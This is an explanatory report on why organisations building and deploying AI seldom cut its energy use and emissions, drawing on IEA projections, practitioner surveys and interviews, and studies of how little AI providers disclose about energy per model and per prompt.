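# Organisational and economic barriers to sustainable AI: awareness, incentives, customer demand and funding

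## What is sustainable AI, and who decides whether it happens?

Sustainable AI means building and using artificial intelligence (AI) in ways whose environmental, social and economic effects people can bear over time. The idea comes from sustainable development, which a United Nations commission led by Gro Harlem Brundtland defined in 1987 as meeting present needs without leaving future generations unable to meet theirs. In AI, the concern is mostly with electricity. Engineers know many ways to cut AI's electricity use and the resulting greenhouse gas emissions, such as choosing a smaller model, reusing an answer instead of computing it again, or running a job where the power supply is clean. Many organisations do none of these things. The people who build and deploy AI give four main explanations: they lack awareness of the problem, governments offer them no incentive, customers do not ask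 for sustainable AI, and nobody funds the work.

*Sustainability of Machine Learning-Enabled Systems* (De Martino, Lambiase and colleagues, 2025), a study of the engineers who build such systems, describes three sides of sustainability. Environmental sustainability concerns energy use, carbon emissions and other ecological effects over a system's life. Social sustainability covers fairness, inclusion, privacy and whether the people affected can understand what a system does. Economic sustainability means that a system stays affordable to build, run and maintain. A chatbot that runs on clean power is still economically unsustainable if it loses money on every user, and socially unsustainable if it discriminates against some of them. Most research has concentrated on the environmental side, which is also the main subject here.

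The best-known terms in the environmental strand of sustainable AI come from *Green AI*, a 2019 paper by Roy Schwartz and colleagues. They used "Red AI" for research that improves accuracy by using ever more compute, the processing work needed to train and run a model, and "Green AI" for research that treats efficiency as a measure of success alongside accuracy.

### How emissions arise

AI models run on specialised chips, mounted in servers, in buildings known as data centres. Training a model means adjusting it on large amounts of data; inference means running the trained model to answer requests. Both draw electricity, and three numbers determine the emissions that follow:

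emissions (kg of CO2) = energy used by the computers (kWh) × PUE × carbon intensity (kg of CO2 per kWh)

Power usage effectiveness (PUE) is a data centre's total energy use divided by the energy that its computers use. A PUE of 1.0 would mean no overhead. Most of the overhead is cooling. According to the International Energy Agency's *Energy demand from AI* (April 2025), servers use around 60% of the electricity in a modern data centre on average, and storage and networking use up to about 10% more, which implies a PUE of roughly 1.4. Cooling takes about 7% of the electricity in efficient "hyperscale" centres, the very large ones that the biggest technology companies run, and over 30% in the less efficient centres that ordinary companies run for themselves.

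Carbon intensity is the amount of greenhouse gas emitted per kilowatt-hour of electricity. It varies by place and hour because it depends on which power stations are running. Kitson (2026), in *CO₂ emissions from data centres will rise by 70% by 2030*, reports that the IEA expects natural gas to supply around 60% of the electricity for data centres in the United States at the end of the decade, coal to supply nearly half for AI data centres in China, and renewables to supply around 70% for data centres in the European Union.

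Suppose a job needs 1,000 kWh of computing in a data centre with a PUE of 1.2, so the building draws 1,200 kWh. The job causes 480 kg of CO2 emissions on a grid that emits 0.4 kg per kWh, but only 60 kg on a grid that emits 0.05 kg per kWh. On the dirtier grid, improving the PUE to 1.1 would cut emissions only to 440 kg. Halving the computing instead would cut them to 240 kg and take 600 kWh off the electricity bill.

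The formula covers operation only, so it leaves out the emissions from making the chips and constructing the building. It also leaves out the water that many cooling systems consume.

### How much electricity data centres use, and how much of it is AI

Data centres worldwide used 485 terawatt-hours (TWh, a billion kilowatt-hours each) of electricity in 2025, 17% more than the year before, according to the IEA's *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly* (April 2026). They accounted for about 1.7% of the 28,600 TWh used worldwide, a total reported in the IEA's *Global electricity demand growth set to accelerate* (2026). Only ten countries used more electricity than the world's data centres that year, according to a UN study cited in Wright's *UN chief urges AI firms to 'come clean' over environmental footprint* (2026).

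In April the IEA expected data centres to use 950 TWh of electricity in 2030, around 3% of world demand. Its *World Energy Outlook*, published in November 2026, gives a slightly higher figure of about 1,000 TWh. Euronews' *Data centre energy demand could double by 2030, IEA warns* (2026) notes that this figure comes from the agency's Stated Policies Scenario. Evans (2026) explains in *IEA: 'Largest energy shock in history' is 'turbocharging' electrification* that the scenario counts policies governments have firmly developed, including some not yet in force, but leaves out pledges with no firm policy behind them. Kitson reports that data centres' emissions rise by 70% over the same period. If electricity use doubles while emissions rise by 70%, emissions per kilowatt-hour fall by about 15%, far too little to offset the growth.

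The IEA's 2025 base case projects that data-centre electricity consumption in Europe, including countries outside the EU, will grow by more than 45 TWh, or 70%, between 2024 and 2030, which implies a rise from about 65 TWh to about 110 TWh. The EU aims to triple its data-centre capacity, according to the European Commission's *EU takes steps to rate and set minimum standards for data centres* (2026), so actual consumption may be higher.

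AI's share of this electricity use is less certain. Many data centres run AI alongside other software, and the IEA acknowledges that no comprehensive statistics exist on how often and how intensively people use AI. The agency instead tracks data centres designed for AI, whose consumption grew by 50% in 2025. *Key questions on energy and AI* (Kauf, 2026), a set of IEA slides, shows these centres tripling their consumption between 2025 and 2030 while conventional ones grow by 40%. Combined with the IEA's totals of 485 TWh for 2025 and 950 TWh for 2030, these growth rates imply that AI centres used about 170 TWh in 2025, roughly a third of the total, and would use about 510 TWh in 2030, a little over half. These estimates are rough because the growth rates are rounded, some AI runs in conventional centres, and AI centres may do other work.

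The balance of AI electricity use "has already shifted decisively from training to inference", according to an International Energy Agency (IEA) finding quoted in the newsletter *The IEA Weighs in*. The IEA also reports that the energy needed for any given task has fallen at least tenfold a year, and the newsletter puts a simple text query at only about 0.34 watt-hours. Total use still grows because more people use AI and they give it heavier work. Generating video, or having an AI agent carry out a long task, can take hundreds or thousands of times more energy than a short text answer. Some of the growth may be a rebound effect, in which efficiency makes something cheaper and people use more of it.

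The IEA's 2025 scenarios for data centre electricity use in 2035 range from around 700 TWh, if companies adopt AI more slowly than expected, to more than 1,700 TWh, if adoption is rapid. The High Efficiency Case assumes faster progress on efficient software, hardware and buildings than the base case, which already includes some efficiency gains. In this scenario, the same digital services use over 15% less electricity than in the base case, assuming that demand does not rise in response to the lower cost.

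### Practices that cut emissions

Only some sustainable AI practices also save money, which helps explain why teams do or do not adopt them.

Practices that reduce computation cut both cost and emissions. The simplest is to use a smaller model where it is good enough. Engineers can also compress a large model, either by storing its internal numbers at lower precision (quantisation) or by training a small model to imitate it (distillation). Routing uses a quick check to send easy requests to a small model and hard ones to a large model. Caching stores work for reuse, such as the answer to a common question or the processed form of a long document that many requests refer to. Grouping requests lets a chip handle many at once, which reduces waste because an idle chip still draws power and costs money. In training, teams can start from an existing model and run fewer experiments. De Martino and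 colleagues list lighter models and reuse under both environmental and economic sustainability.

Emissions-only practices cut emissions without cutting cost. They mainly involve choosing where and when to run a job, such as using a region with plentiful hydroelectric or nuclear power, or waiting until more wind power is available. In the example above, moving the job to the cleaner grid avoided 420 kg of CO2 but saved no electricity. Whether the bill changes depends on local prices, and it may go up. Waiting also adds costs when expensive chips stand idle or a product ships late. Training jobs can sometimes be delayed, but chatbot users need prompt replies, so the shift from training to inference has left fewer opportunities to choose when jobs run, though providers can still choose where to serve some requests.

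Better cooling and emissions measurement are both common but fit neither group well. Better cooling lowers the PUE without changing the processing work, so it saves money for whoever pays the electricity bill. Measurement saves nothing by itself, but it helps a team find which of its jobs are worth changing. The team estimates each job's emissions by multiplying the electricity its chips use by the PUE and the carbon intensity.

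A company that cares only about costs has a reason to adopt practices that save compute. To adopt practices that only reduce emissions, a company needs another reason, such as a regulation, a customer requirement, a carbon price or its own convictions.

### Who controls what, and who pays

An insurance company might put a chatbot on its website. When a customer types a question, the insurer's software adds instructions and some policy documents, then sends the whole text to a model that an AI company runs. The AI company rents chips from a cloud company, which keeps them in a building that a data-centre operator powers and cools. The AI company is usually called the provider, because it develops a model and offers it to others, and the insurer is called the deployer, because it uses the model in its own product. Investors and governments are outside this chain but influence every part of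 it.

| Party | What it controls | What it pays for |
|---|---|---|
| Data-centre operator | Site, cooling and power contracts | Building, grid connection and electricity, which it may charge on to tenants |
| Cloud company | Which chips to buy, how fully to use them, which regions to offer | Chips, plus its own data centres or space and power in someone else's |
| Provider | Model size, compression, routing, efficiency of the software that serves requests | Compute for training and inference |
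| Deployer | Which model to use, when to call it, how much text to send, whether to cache answers | Usually a price per unit of text processed, or a subscription |
| End user | What to ask, and how often | Often nothing, or a flat fee |
| Government | Permits, grid rules, taxes, reporting duties, its own purchases | Subsidies and tax breaks |
| Investor | Which projects get capital, and on what terms | The build-out, in exchange for expected returns |

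One company can appear in several rows. Google develops models, rents out cloud computing and runs its own data centres, so it can act on every term of the emissions formula. The insurer can pick a smaller model, shorten its prompts, cache common answers and sometimes choose the region where its requests run, but it cannot change the cooling system. The provider, deployer and user together determine how much computing happens, and the operator sets the PUE. Carbon intensity depends on where operators build, which regions cloud companies offer and what kind of power stations supply the local grid.

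The pace of data centre building, and with it the growth in energy use, increasingly depends on what lenders and shareholders expect to earn, because data centres now cost more than the largest technology companies can fund from their own balance sheets. These companies spent over $400 billion on capital projects in 2025, and the IEA expects that to rise by another 75% in 2026. Governments can promote this expansion and regulate it at the same time. The EU aims to triple its data centre capacity. Meanwhile, the European Commission proposed a common rating scheme for data centres in September 2026 and plans to propose legislation on minimum performance standards in the second quarter of 2027.

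Economists call a cost an externality when it falls on people other than those who cause it. The 480 kg of CO2 in the example adds to warming for everyone, while the company that ran the job pays only for its computing. A carbon price, such as the one the EU's emissions trading system puts on power stations, adds part of that cost to the electricity bill. Without such a price, running the job on the clean grid can cost a company the same as running it on the dirty one.

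A split incentive arises when the party that could save energy is not the one that pays for it. In many shared data centres, the operator chooses the cooling equipment and the tenants pay for the electricity, so an operator that buys a better system bears the expense while its tenants get the savings. A similar split exists between companies and the people who use their AI. An insurer that runs a chatbot pays for every extra paragraph it writes, so the insurer has a reason to keep answers short, but a customer who asks for a longer answer pays nothing.

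## What do AI practitioners say stops them?

De Martino and colleagues asked 203 practitioners (people who build or run AI systems) what stops them from working more sustainably. The most common answer, given by 36%, was that governments offer no incentive, but several others came within a few points of it. Interviews suggest a more general reason, which is that most organisations rank sustainability below speed, cost savings and getting a product to work.

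### The barriers on the list

De Martino and colleagues interviewed eight engineers, five of them Italian, about how they understood sustainability, what they did about it and what got in their way. The researchers then listed the obstacles in an online survey, recruited respondents through Prolific, a website that pays people to answer questionnaires, and collected 134 valid responses in August 2023. Nearly half of these respondents came from Africa, so the researchers surveyed another 69 people in January 2025 to improve the regional balance.

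Respondents could also describe obstacles not on the list. Their answers brought the total to 14, which the researchers sorted into four groups. The table gives the share of respondents who reported each listed obstacle. Obstacles that came up only in written answers have no percentage.

| Group | Obstacle | Share of respondents |
|---|---|---|
| Organizational and Economic Support | Lack of government incentives | 36.45% |
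| | Lack of customer demand | 28.08% |
| | Lack of awareness (on the survey list: lack of publicity from companies) | 28.08% |
| | Lack of financial support | Written answers only |
| Norms, Standards, and Guidelines | Lack of methods for building sustainability in | 34.98% |
| | Lack of metrics | 30.54% |
| | Lack of a sustainability standard | Written answers only |
| | Sustainability left out of the design stage | Written answers only |
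| Skills and Human Resources | Lack of software frameworks | 31.53% |
| | Lack of courses | 26.11% |
| | Lack of staff training | Written answers only |
| | Sustainability slows development down | Written answers only |
| Responsibility and Ethics | Lack of ethical trust in machine learning | 20.20% |
| | Lack of accountability for models | Written answers only |
| On the survey list but in no group | Lack of motivation | 33.00% |
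| | Never had problems | 6.40% |

The group on organisational and economic support covers awareness, government incentives, customer demand and money. Each of these labels is vaguer than it looks.

Only one of the eight interviewees raised awareness, saying that the public hears little about sustainable development work, so companies get little credit for it. The survey had no "lack of awareness" item. Its closest items were lack of publicity from companies and lack of motivation, and neither shows whether practitioners know about AI's energy use. The survey could not have shown this anyway, because the researchers screened out people who knew little about sustainability or machine learning, including 150 of 300 recruits in the first round.

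Three interviewees complained about a lack of government incentives, by which they meant both money and regulation. One said that companies pursue green projects for the sake of their brand, and wanted more laws because "if it is mandatory they cannot avoid it". The 36% may therefore include both people who want subsidies and people who want stricter rules for their employers.

Two interviewees said that customers give companies no reason to build sustainable systems. The survey did not ask whether respondents' customers had ever been offered a lower-emission product, so the 28% reflects what practitioners believe about their customers.

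The survey's list of barriers did not include funding, so lack of money came up only when respondents wrote in their own answers. Those who did described sustainability projects as expensive and the funds for them as scarce. The survey can't show how many of the 203 respondents would have chosen funding if it had been listed. De Martino and colleagues distinguish this problem from a lack of time, since a well-funded project can still be short of time, and a project with a small budget can succeed if the organisation makes sustainability a priority.

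The order of the percentages means little. The shares cluster around 30%, and even in a random sample of 203 people, each would have a margin of error of six or seven percentage points, so the survey cannot establish that government incentives matter more than metrics or software frameworks. The respondents were also paid volunteers rather than a random sample, and 40% of them had less than two years' experience. The order was different in the interviews, where all eight engineers complained about the lack of software frameworks for sustainability, while government incentives came up in three.

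Respondents rated each obstacle on a five-point scale from "Not Relevant" to "Very Relevant", but the researchers report a single percentage for each one and do not explain which ratings counted towards it. The questions also covered environmental, social and economic sustainability together, so some of the people who reported a lack of methods or incentives may have been thinking about fairness. The tool that respondents used most was Microsoft's Fairlearn, which checks AI models for bias (41%), ahead of CodeCarbon, which estimates emissions (34%).

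### Competing priorities

The list also had no option for an employer's own priorities, which seem to matter a lot. In *Developer Attitudes and Practices Towards Optimizing Software Energy Consumption*, Weber, Mailach and colleagues (2026) surveyed 134 software developers, who did not work specifically in AI. Of the 89 whose projects did not have energy use as an explicit priority, 55 (62%) cited lack of management interest, the most common reason. Lack of customer demand was cited by 46 (52%), and the same number said that energy was irrelevant to what their software did. Fewer cited lack of expertise (32), lack of time (31) or complexity (16).

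The two surveys asked different people different questions, so their percentages are not comparable. Still, a large majority of these developers named their own managers as a reason, which the Prolific respondents could do only by writing it in.

Sampatsing, Vos and colleagues (2025) interviewed 11 people from 10 organisations in the Netherlands between April and June 2024 for *How Do Companies Manage the Environmental Sustainability of AI?* The organisations were two banks, two consultancies, a semiconductor company, an electronics manufacturer, a humanitarian charity and three data science firms with no more than ten employees. All 11 people used ready-made AI tools from large technology companies, which makes their organisations deployers, but four also used AI that their own organisations had built.

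Nine of the 11 said their main reason for adopting AI was to save time and money. Four mentioned the hype around AI, two personal interest, two security and one better quality. Everyone knew that AI harmed the environment, and most talked about carbon or energy, but the researchers found that this played no significant part in decisions to adopt it. One organisation's AI board had considered the environmental impact and judged it very small, but the person in charge of sustainable IT there disagreed.

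Five interviewees used the words "not yet" when they talked about measuring or reducing AI's impact. A product owner at the charity said the team first had to build a tool that worked and met its users' needs, and would look at sustainability afterwards. Respondents to the survey by De Martino and colleagues said that teams ignore sustainability when they design a model and then find it hard to add later. By then, they have already chosen the model's size and structure, which largely determine its energy use.

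*As an individual, I suppose you can't really do much* (Görücü, Ren and colleagues, 2025), a study from King's College London, found the same ranking among 23 machine-learning practitioners who cared about the climate. Most of the interviewees, who worked in universities and companies, treated sustainability as "nice to have", less important than speed, market competition and managing their time. Cooper's *Empowering engineers to tackle the AI sustainability crisis* reports that the participants worked mainly in the UK, Turkey and China, and that several also cited a lack of client demand and having no one inside the organisation to hold them to account. One participant said that sustainability is "not a metric of performance".

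Ordinary software teams face similar pressure. *Integrating Energy Efficiency into Software Development* (Hennig, Schulte and colleagues, 2026) reports interviews with ten professional developers, who rarely considered energy efficiency explicitly in their daily work. They saved energy mostly as a by-product of making software faster, and named limited awareness and the focus on delivering on time as the main barriers. The study is weak evidence by itself because the developers came from the researchers' own professional networks and the interviews averaged only 22 minutes, but its findings are consistent with those of the larger studies.

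### What organisations measure and do

Few of the Dutch interviewees had figures on the environmental impact of their AI. Sampatsing and colleagues found one, the sustainable IT lead at a bank that used a software tool to estimate its AI's carbon footprint. Four others tracked tokens, the small chunks of text that AI companies count when they charge for a model's use. One of the four said their company did this to control costs, and that it could convert the figures into emissions but had not done so.

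Six of the 11 said they did nothing to reduce the environmental impact of their AI. One of the six was the sustainable IT lead whose company measured its emissions. This is a single case, but it suggests that measuring emissions does not lead to action unless somebody has a reason to act.

The other five interviewees described six kinds of action:

- Three avoided using AI where a simpler tool would do, such as an ordinary dashboard.
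- Two avoided needlessly large models.
- One organisation ran workshops on writing better prompts, so that staff would need fewer attempts to get a useful answer.
- One person reused existing AI solutions, and the same person cached results.
- One considered where a model ran and picked the location with the lowest environmental impact.

Only the choice of location reduces emissions alone. All the other practices reduce computing, so a company that cared only about its bill could have adopted them too. The interviews do not show how much of the motivation was environmental concern rather than cost.

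The survey by De Martino and colleagues shows a similar pattern on a larger scale. Among respondents, 67% said that their teams optimised processor use to save energy, 57% used cloud services instead of their own machines, and 36% reduced the size of their models. Only 3% had adopted none of the listed practices, which did not include running jobs where or when electricity is cleaner. The respondents who reported a lack of incentives had therefore already adopted many measures that can pay for themselves, and the survey provides almost no evidence about measures that need some other motive.

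In a survey by Weber and colleagues, developers cited practical reasons for saving energy more often than ethical ones. Of the 134 developers surveyed, 45 said that energy use directly influenced decisions in their projects. Another 58 worked on things that affect energy use, such as speed, memory or battery life, without treating energy as a goal. When asked to explain whether reducing energy use was worth the effort, developers mentioned practical benefits, such as a lower electricity bill or longer battery life, in 22 answers. They mentioned concern for the climate or a sense of professional duty in six. One developer who worked on cloud software saw no need to think about energy separately because it "already correlates with spending". Another, who faced a split incentive, gave a different reason for not bothering: "I don't pay the bills".

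These figures all depend on what people knew and chose to tell researchers. Two of the Dutch interviewees worked for the same consultancy. One, a managing director, said they avoided AI where it was unnecessary, while the other, a business architecture manager, reported no measures. An interview with one employee is a weak guide to what a company with over 100,000 staff does.

Researchers can check such accounts against program code, which records what developers built. *Green Architectural Tactics in ML-enabled Systems* (2026) used language models to search the code of machine-learning projects for design choices that save energy. Developers had adopted some of these choices consistently across projects and others only occasionally. Although code usually cannot show why a team left a measure out, the researchers connect the gaps to organisational resistance, low awareness and worries about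 cost, especially in larger projects where many people must coordinate and priorities compete.

### Who practitioners think should act

Many practitioners believe the power to reduce emissions lies with somebody else. Several of the 23 people Görücü and colleagues interviewed felt guilty or anxious about the climate but saw little they could do. A PhD student said that refusing to use the university's high-performance computer out of concern for penguins "wouldn't go down so well" with a supervisor. This is a real constraint, because supervisors decide what counts as progress in a university, as managers do in a company.

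Other participants argued that their own work hardly mattered. They called their models "lightweight" or "basic", said they often ran them on local machines, and blamed the companies behind large language models. This may be a fair point for someone who trains a small model on a laptop, but it is a weaker defence for someone whose product sends thousands of requests a day to a large model, because that person can usually choose a smaller model or send fewer requests.

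The most common complaint that Sampatsing and colleagues recorded, made by five of the 11 Dutch interviewees, was that large AI companies were not open enough about the environmental impact of their tools or did not take enough responsibility for it. The founder of a small data science firm said that because the firm did not run its own hardware, "I do not feel in control". Three interviewees said that sustainability had a lower priority than other concerns, one said that there was no budget for it, and one described a gap between the IT and sustainability departments. The researchers did not record a lack of customer demand or government incentives as an obstacle, though both are prominent in the larger survey.

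The difference may come from the work people do. A deployer that buys access to a model through a web service depends on the provider for emissions figures, while an engineer who trains a model can measure the electricity directly. The method may also explain it, because the Dutch interviewees answered an open question, whereas people who see "lack of government incentives" on a list may agree with it without having thought of it themselves.

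The IT consultant who described the gap between departments said that IT staff suspected they were causing harm but did not know what to change, while sustainability staff knew what should change but not how to do it in software. The Green Software Foundation's *Closing the Accountability Gap* reports that practitioners at a green software conference in Paris made the same complaint in December 2025. They said that the people who report on emissions have little contact with the people who could reduce them, that engineers cannot see energy use at the level where they make decisions, and that delivery pressure leaves no time for the work.

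The group disagreed about the remedy. Some wanted a dedicated sustainability team, while others feared that everyone else would then leave the problem to the "green guy". They settled on a temporary team that would train others and then dissolve. The exercise had only 12 participants in the first round and six in the second. The organisers used AI to help extract points from the first round, and 45% of those points came from one person's response.

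Practitioners in the King's College study widely supported regulation, and discussed carbon taxes, limits on how long companies keep data, and incentives for sustainable practices. But Cooper reports that they doubted such measures would happen, because of lobbying, competition between governments and the difficulty of regulating computing that is spread across many places.

When Sampatsing and colleagues asked their 11 Dutch interviewees about the EU AI Act, ten were unfamiliar with it or had taken no measures to comply with it. The Act, the EU's general law on AI, encourages companies to limit AI's environmental impact, partly through voluntary codes of conduct. The eleventh interviewee, a co-founder of a small data science firm, kept the law in mind when working with AI but did not know that it had environmental provisions. The interviews took place a few months before the Act came into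 force in August 2024, which partly explains these answers. One interviewee said that the Act's risk categories, which determine what companies may use AI for, had drawn attention away from everything else in it.

The Corporate Sustainability Reporting Directive (CSRD), an EU law that makes larger companies report on their environmental and social effects, had more influence. It covered the employers of seven interviewees, and six of them said their companies complied with it. The sustainable IT lead at the bank welcomed it because it strengthened their department's position. But complying did not necessarily mean looking at AI. The business architecture manager said the consultancy did not yet report the impact of individual client projects, although it intended to.

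Four of the seven people whose employers the directive covered had taken some step to reduce AI's impact, compared with one of the other four. This is weak evidence at best that the directive had an effect. It applies to companies above a certain size, so company size could explain any difference, and the difference would disappear if one or two people had answered differently.

### Reasons or excuses?

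Practitioners mostly name barriers created by other people. They say that governments offer no incentives, customers do not ask for sustainable AI, managers are not interested and providers do not publish figures. All of this could be true, but people would also say it if they wanted to explain why they had not done something they considered right.

Weber and colleagues found a sign of this tendency when they asked 134 developers how important the energy use of their software was to themselves and to others. Of these, 59 said it was important to them, but only 21 thought it was important to their colleagues, 27 to their company and 32 to their customers. The researchers suggest that developers may hold high standards that they cannot meet under the constraints of their work, or may have a flattering view of themselves. The survey may also have attracted unusually concerned people, since the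 researchers advertised it partly through a German green software association. Whatever the explanation, developers' statements about how little their customers and managers care are second-hand, and researchers would need to ask the customers and managers to check them.

The complaint about missing tools is easier to test. Of 35 developers whose projects took energy into account, 10 told Weber and colleagues that they had automated energy measurement, which their tools already ran with the other tests on new code. The researchers conclude that awareness and organisational priorities hold developers back more than technical difficulty does. That conclusion probably goes too far for AI teams that rely on an outside provider, because they cannot meter the power used in the provider's data centre.

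Some of these findings are stronger because of who took part. Sinem Görücü, who led the King's College study, described its participants as "a self-selective group of climate conscious people" in King's College London's *AI engineers don't feel empowered to tackle sustainability crisis, new research suggests* (2025). The Dutch interviewees, some of whom were recruited through a consultancy's network, included people who worked in sustainable IT. If even these people seldom act, the average practitioner probably acts less. Sampatsing and colleagues also warn that senior staff may have presented their companies in a favourable light, in which case the true situation is worse than the interviews suggest. The studies are a poor guide to how many practitioners lack awareness, because those who have never thought about AI's energy use are unlikely to volunteer for an interview about it.

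Practitioners who work on the ethics and safety of AI report similar barriers. *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (2026) reviews 161 studies of how companies handle these issues, and describes limited training, uneven support from organisations, and a lack of measures that fit practitioners' daily work. This suggests that some of the barriers have little to do with sustainability and affect any goal that an organisation does not reward. Görücü is encouraged by responsible AI, which in her view has moved from the edge of the conversation into everyday practice. The review covers six years of research and reports meaningful progress, but the barriers are still substantial.

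Some of the evidence comes from organisations that benefit when companies worry about sustainability. The Green Software Foundation develops standards for measuring software's emissions, and its account of the Paris exercise ends with an invitation to join. Hennig and colleagues did their interviews for a project that is developing AI tools to make code more energy-efficient. The Dutch study was a collaboration with Accenture, a consulting firm that advises clients on sustainable technology, though the study's unflattering results show little sign of Accenture's influence.

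Forecasts from firms that sell advice to executives need similar caution, because the forecasts also help to sell the advice. Gartner, a research and advisory company, predicted in 2024 that 30% of large global companies would include sustainability among the formal requirements for their software by 2027, up from less than 10%. De Martino and colleagues cite the prediction as a sign that industry is taking the subject more seriously. But a company can add sustainability to its requirements without changing how its engineers choose a model.

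## Do teams lack awareness, or figures they can act on?

"Lack of awareness" can describe three problems. A team may not know that AI uses a lot of energy, how much its own system uses, or what to change. Publicity helps only with the first problem. The second requires measurements, and the third requires training.

Lack of awareness seems rare, at least among the people researchers have questioned. All 11 of the Dutch interviewees knew that AI harms the environment, but only one had figures for their employer's AI. The Institute for Sustainable Futures at the University of Technology Sydney found a similar gap when it surveyed IT managers in Australia and New Zealand in April and May 2024, with funding from the data-storage company Pure Storage. Of the respondents, 72% had adopted AI or were piloting it. Asked how much AI would raise energy consumption, 53% were unsure, 15% expected a rise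 of more than half, 8% expected it to double and 11% expected it to treble. Some managers were nonetheless acting or planning to act. To offset AI's energy use, 23% were concentrating on using equipment better and 18% were investing in green energy, while only 4% were limiting their use of AI.

### What providers publish

Deployers depend on their providers for figures on energy use. *Misinformation by Omission* (Luccioni, Gamazaychikov and colleagues, 2025) examined 754 notable AI models released between 2010 and early 2025. It classed a model as "direct disclosure" if its developer reported energy use or emissions, and as "indirect disclosure" if the developer published the training compute or the model itself, which lets outsiders make an estimate. The rest had no disclosure. Direct disclosure peaked in 2022, at 10% of that year's notable models, then fell as more developers kept their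 models closed. By the first quarter of 2025, most notable models had no disclosure.

The researchers also looked at which models people use. OpenRouter, a service through which software developers reach many companies' models, publishes how many tokens each model handles. Of the 20 most used models in May 2025, one had direct disclosure, three had indirect disclosure and 16 had none. Models with direct disclosure handled 2% of tokens, those with indirect disclosure 14% and those with none 84%. OpenRouter does not cover people who use the ChatGPT or Gemini apps, so the 84% does not describe all AI use. Even the 2% may overstate what deployers can use, because Meta's published figures for its Llama models cover training, and deployers need figures for inference.

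*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman et al., 2025) scored 13 companies on whether they published each of 100 items about their main model. Seven companies submitted reports, and the researchers searched public documents for the other six. Two researchers scored every item independently and agreed 89% of the time, and the companies could then contest their scores. Three items covered the energy use, carbon emissions and water use of the final training run. Ten companies, including OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and Amazon, published none of these figures. IBM and Writer, which both sell AI to businesses, published energy and water figures, and Meta published emissions.

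The average score fell from 58 out of 100 in 2024 to about 41 in 2025. Part of the fall came from changes to the test, since 55 items were new and the researchers had made others stricter. But some companies also published less. AI21 Labs, an Israeli developer, disclosed its training energy and emissions in 2024 but not in 2025.

Smaller developers publish little too. *Hugging Carbon* (Wang, Ming and colleagues, 2026) counted disclosures on Hugging Face, the largest public library of AI models, which has had a field for training emissions since 2022. Only 2,422 of more than two million entries used it, and fewer than 200 gave further details in their descriptions. In total, under 0.2% stated any environmental footprint. That share somewhat understates disclosure, because many entries are copies or conversions of existing models that involved no new training.

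Wang and colleagues also tested how accurately outsiders can estimate training emissions that developers don't disclose. They based their estimates on a model's compute, the efficiency of the chips, the data centre's overhead and the local carbon intensity, then compared them with the totals reported for 292 models. Excluding extreme cases, about 74% of the estimates were within a factor of two of the reported totals. That is accurate enough to tell a large footprint from a small one, but the method needs some information about the training, and developers of closed models disclose little.

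### Measuring one's own machines and estimating for someone else's

A team that runs its own chips can measure their energy use with CodeCarbon, which runs alongside a program and records the power that the processors and memory draw. It then multiplies the total energy by the carbon intensity of the local grid. A chip that draws 500 watts on average for ten hours uses 5 kWh, which causes 2 kg of CO2 emissions on a grid that emits 0.4 kg per kWh. This is a minimum, because the team still has to add its share of the emissions from cooling and from machines kept idle in case traffic rises. A team that rents its machines can also use the carbon dashboards of Microsoft Azure, Amazon Web Services or Google Cloud. According to *The Responsible Foundation Model Development Cheatsheet* (2024), each dashboard works only for people who use that company's cloud directly.

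None of this works for a model that a deployer reaches over the internet. If the insurer from the earlier example ran CodeCarbon on its own server, it would measure a machine that mostly waits for replies from the provider's chips, each of which may handle requests from many customers at once. As Wang and colleagues point out, CodeCarbon needs a detailed log of hardware power while the job runs, and only whoever runs the chips can supply one. The insurer could measure a similar open model on its own computer instead, but the figure would probably be too high. Adolf (2026) explains in *Your Laptop Is the Least Efficient AI Data Centre* that a desktop machine usually uses more energy per token than a data centre does.

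Deployers do know their token counts, which are a reasonable stand-in for energy use when the model stays the same. If the insurer sends shorter documents and asks for shorter answers, both tokens and energy fall, though not in exact proportion. Token counts can mislead when used to compare different models. According to Mistral AI's *Our contribution to a global environmental standard for AI* (2025), a model ten times bigger has roughly ten times the impact for the same number of tokens. A team that moved to a model ten times bigger and halved its tokens would therefore still have about five times its previous footprint.

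In figures collected by Luccioni and colleagues, Google's small Gemma 7B used 19 Wh of chip energy to answer 1,000 text requests, while Cohere's Command-R Plus used 3,426 Wh, about 180 times as much. The benchmark runs one request at a time, which probably overstates the energy that either model would use in a busy data centre.

In September 2026, the Sustainable AI Group, where Luccioni and Gamazaychikov now work, released CLEER, a method for estimating the energy use of closed models. The group measures open models on known chips, matches each closed model to the open models with the closest observed performance, and derives a range of energy per token. The *CLEER Dashboard* draws on more than 2,400 test runs and converts these ranges into emissions. By default, it assumes that a data centre burns gas on site, emitting 640 g of CO2 equivalent per kWh, and has a PUE of 1.45. Users can change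 both values, but few deployers know the right ones for their provider. Only the providers could check the energy ranges against their own meter readings.

Some large deployers already pay for estimates of this kind. The BBC, Spotify, Sky and Netflix funded the Carbon Trust's *The carbon impact of AI video generation* (2026), which examines how the media industry uses AI video and how to measure its emissions.

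A deployer can start saving energy without precise figures. Shorter prompts, cached answers and a smaller model from the same family all cut computing. The deployer does need figures to compare two providers, choose the cleaner of two regions or report how much it has saved. The shortage of data is therefore a good explanation for inaction on practices that reduce only emissions, but a weak one for inaction on wasted computing.

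### Why the published figures per prompt do not compare

When companies don't publish energy figures, guesses spread. Luccioni and colleagues traced the popular claim that a ChatGPT request uses 3 Wh, ten times as much as a Google search, to a 2023 remark by Alphabet's chairman, John Hennessy. He told Reuters that an exchange with a language model probably cost ten times as much as a search. A researcher then combined this remark with a figure of 0.3 Wh per search from a 2009 Google blog post. In April 2025, Luccioni and colleagues analysed 100 news articles about ChatGPT's energy use and found that 53 repeated the claim in some form, while only five called for caution or more transparency.

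Three companies published their own figures in the summer of 2025. Google's are in *Measuring the environmental impact of delivering AI at Google Scale* (Elsworth, Huang and colleagues, 2025). Mistral, a French developer, commissioned a life-cycle study with the French ecological transition agency. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, gave his company's figures in a parenthesis in a blog post, which the programmer Simon Willison quotes.

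| | Google | Mistral | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Request | Median text prompt in the Gemini app, May 2025 | 400-token reply from the Le Chat assistant | "Average" ChatGPT query |
| Energy | 0.24 Wh | Not given | 0.34 Wh |
| Emissions (CO2 equivalent) | 0.03 g | 1.14 g | Not given |
| Water | 0.26 mL | 45 mL | About 0.3 mL |
| Includes | AI chips, other processors and memory, idle machines, cooling and other overhead, making the hardware | Electricity for servers and cooling, making the hardware | Not stated |
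| Leaves out | Training, data storage, outside networks, users' devices | Training (reported separately), users' devices | Not stated |

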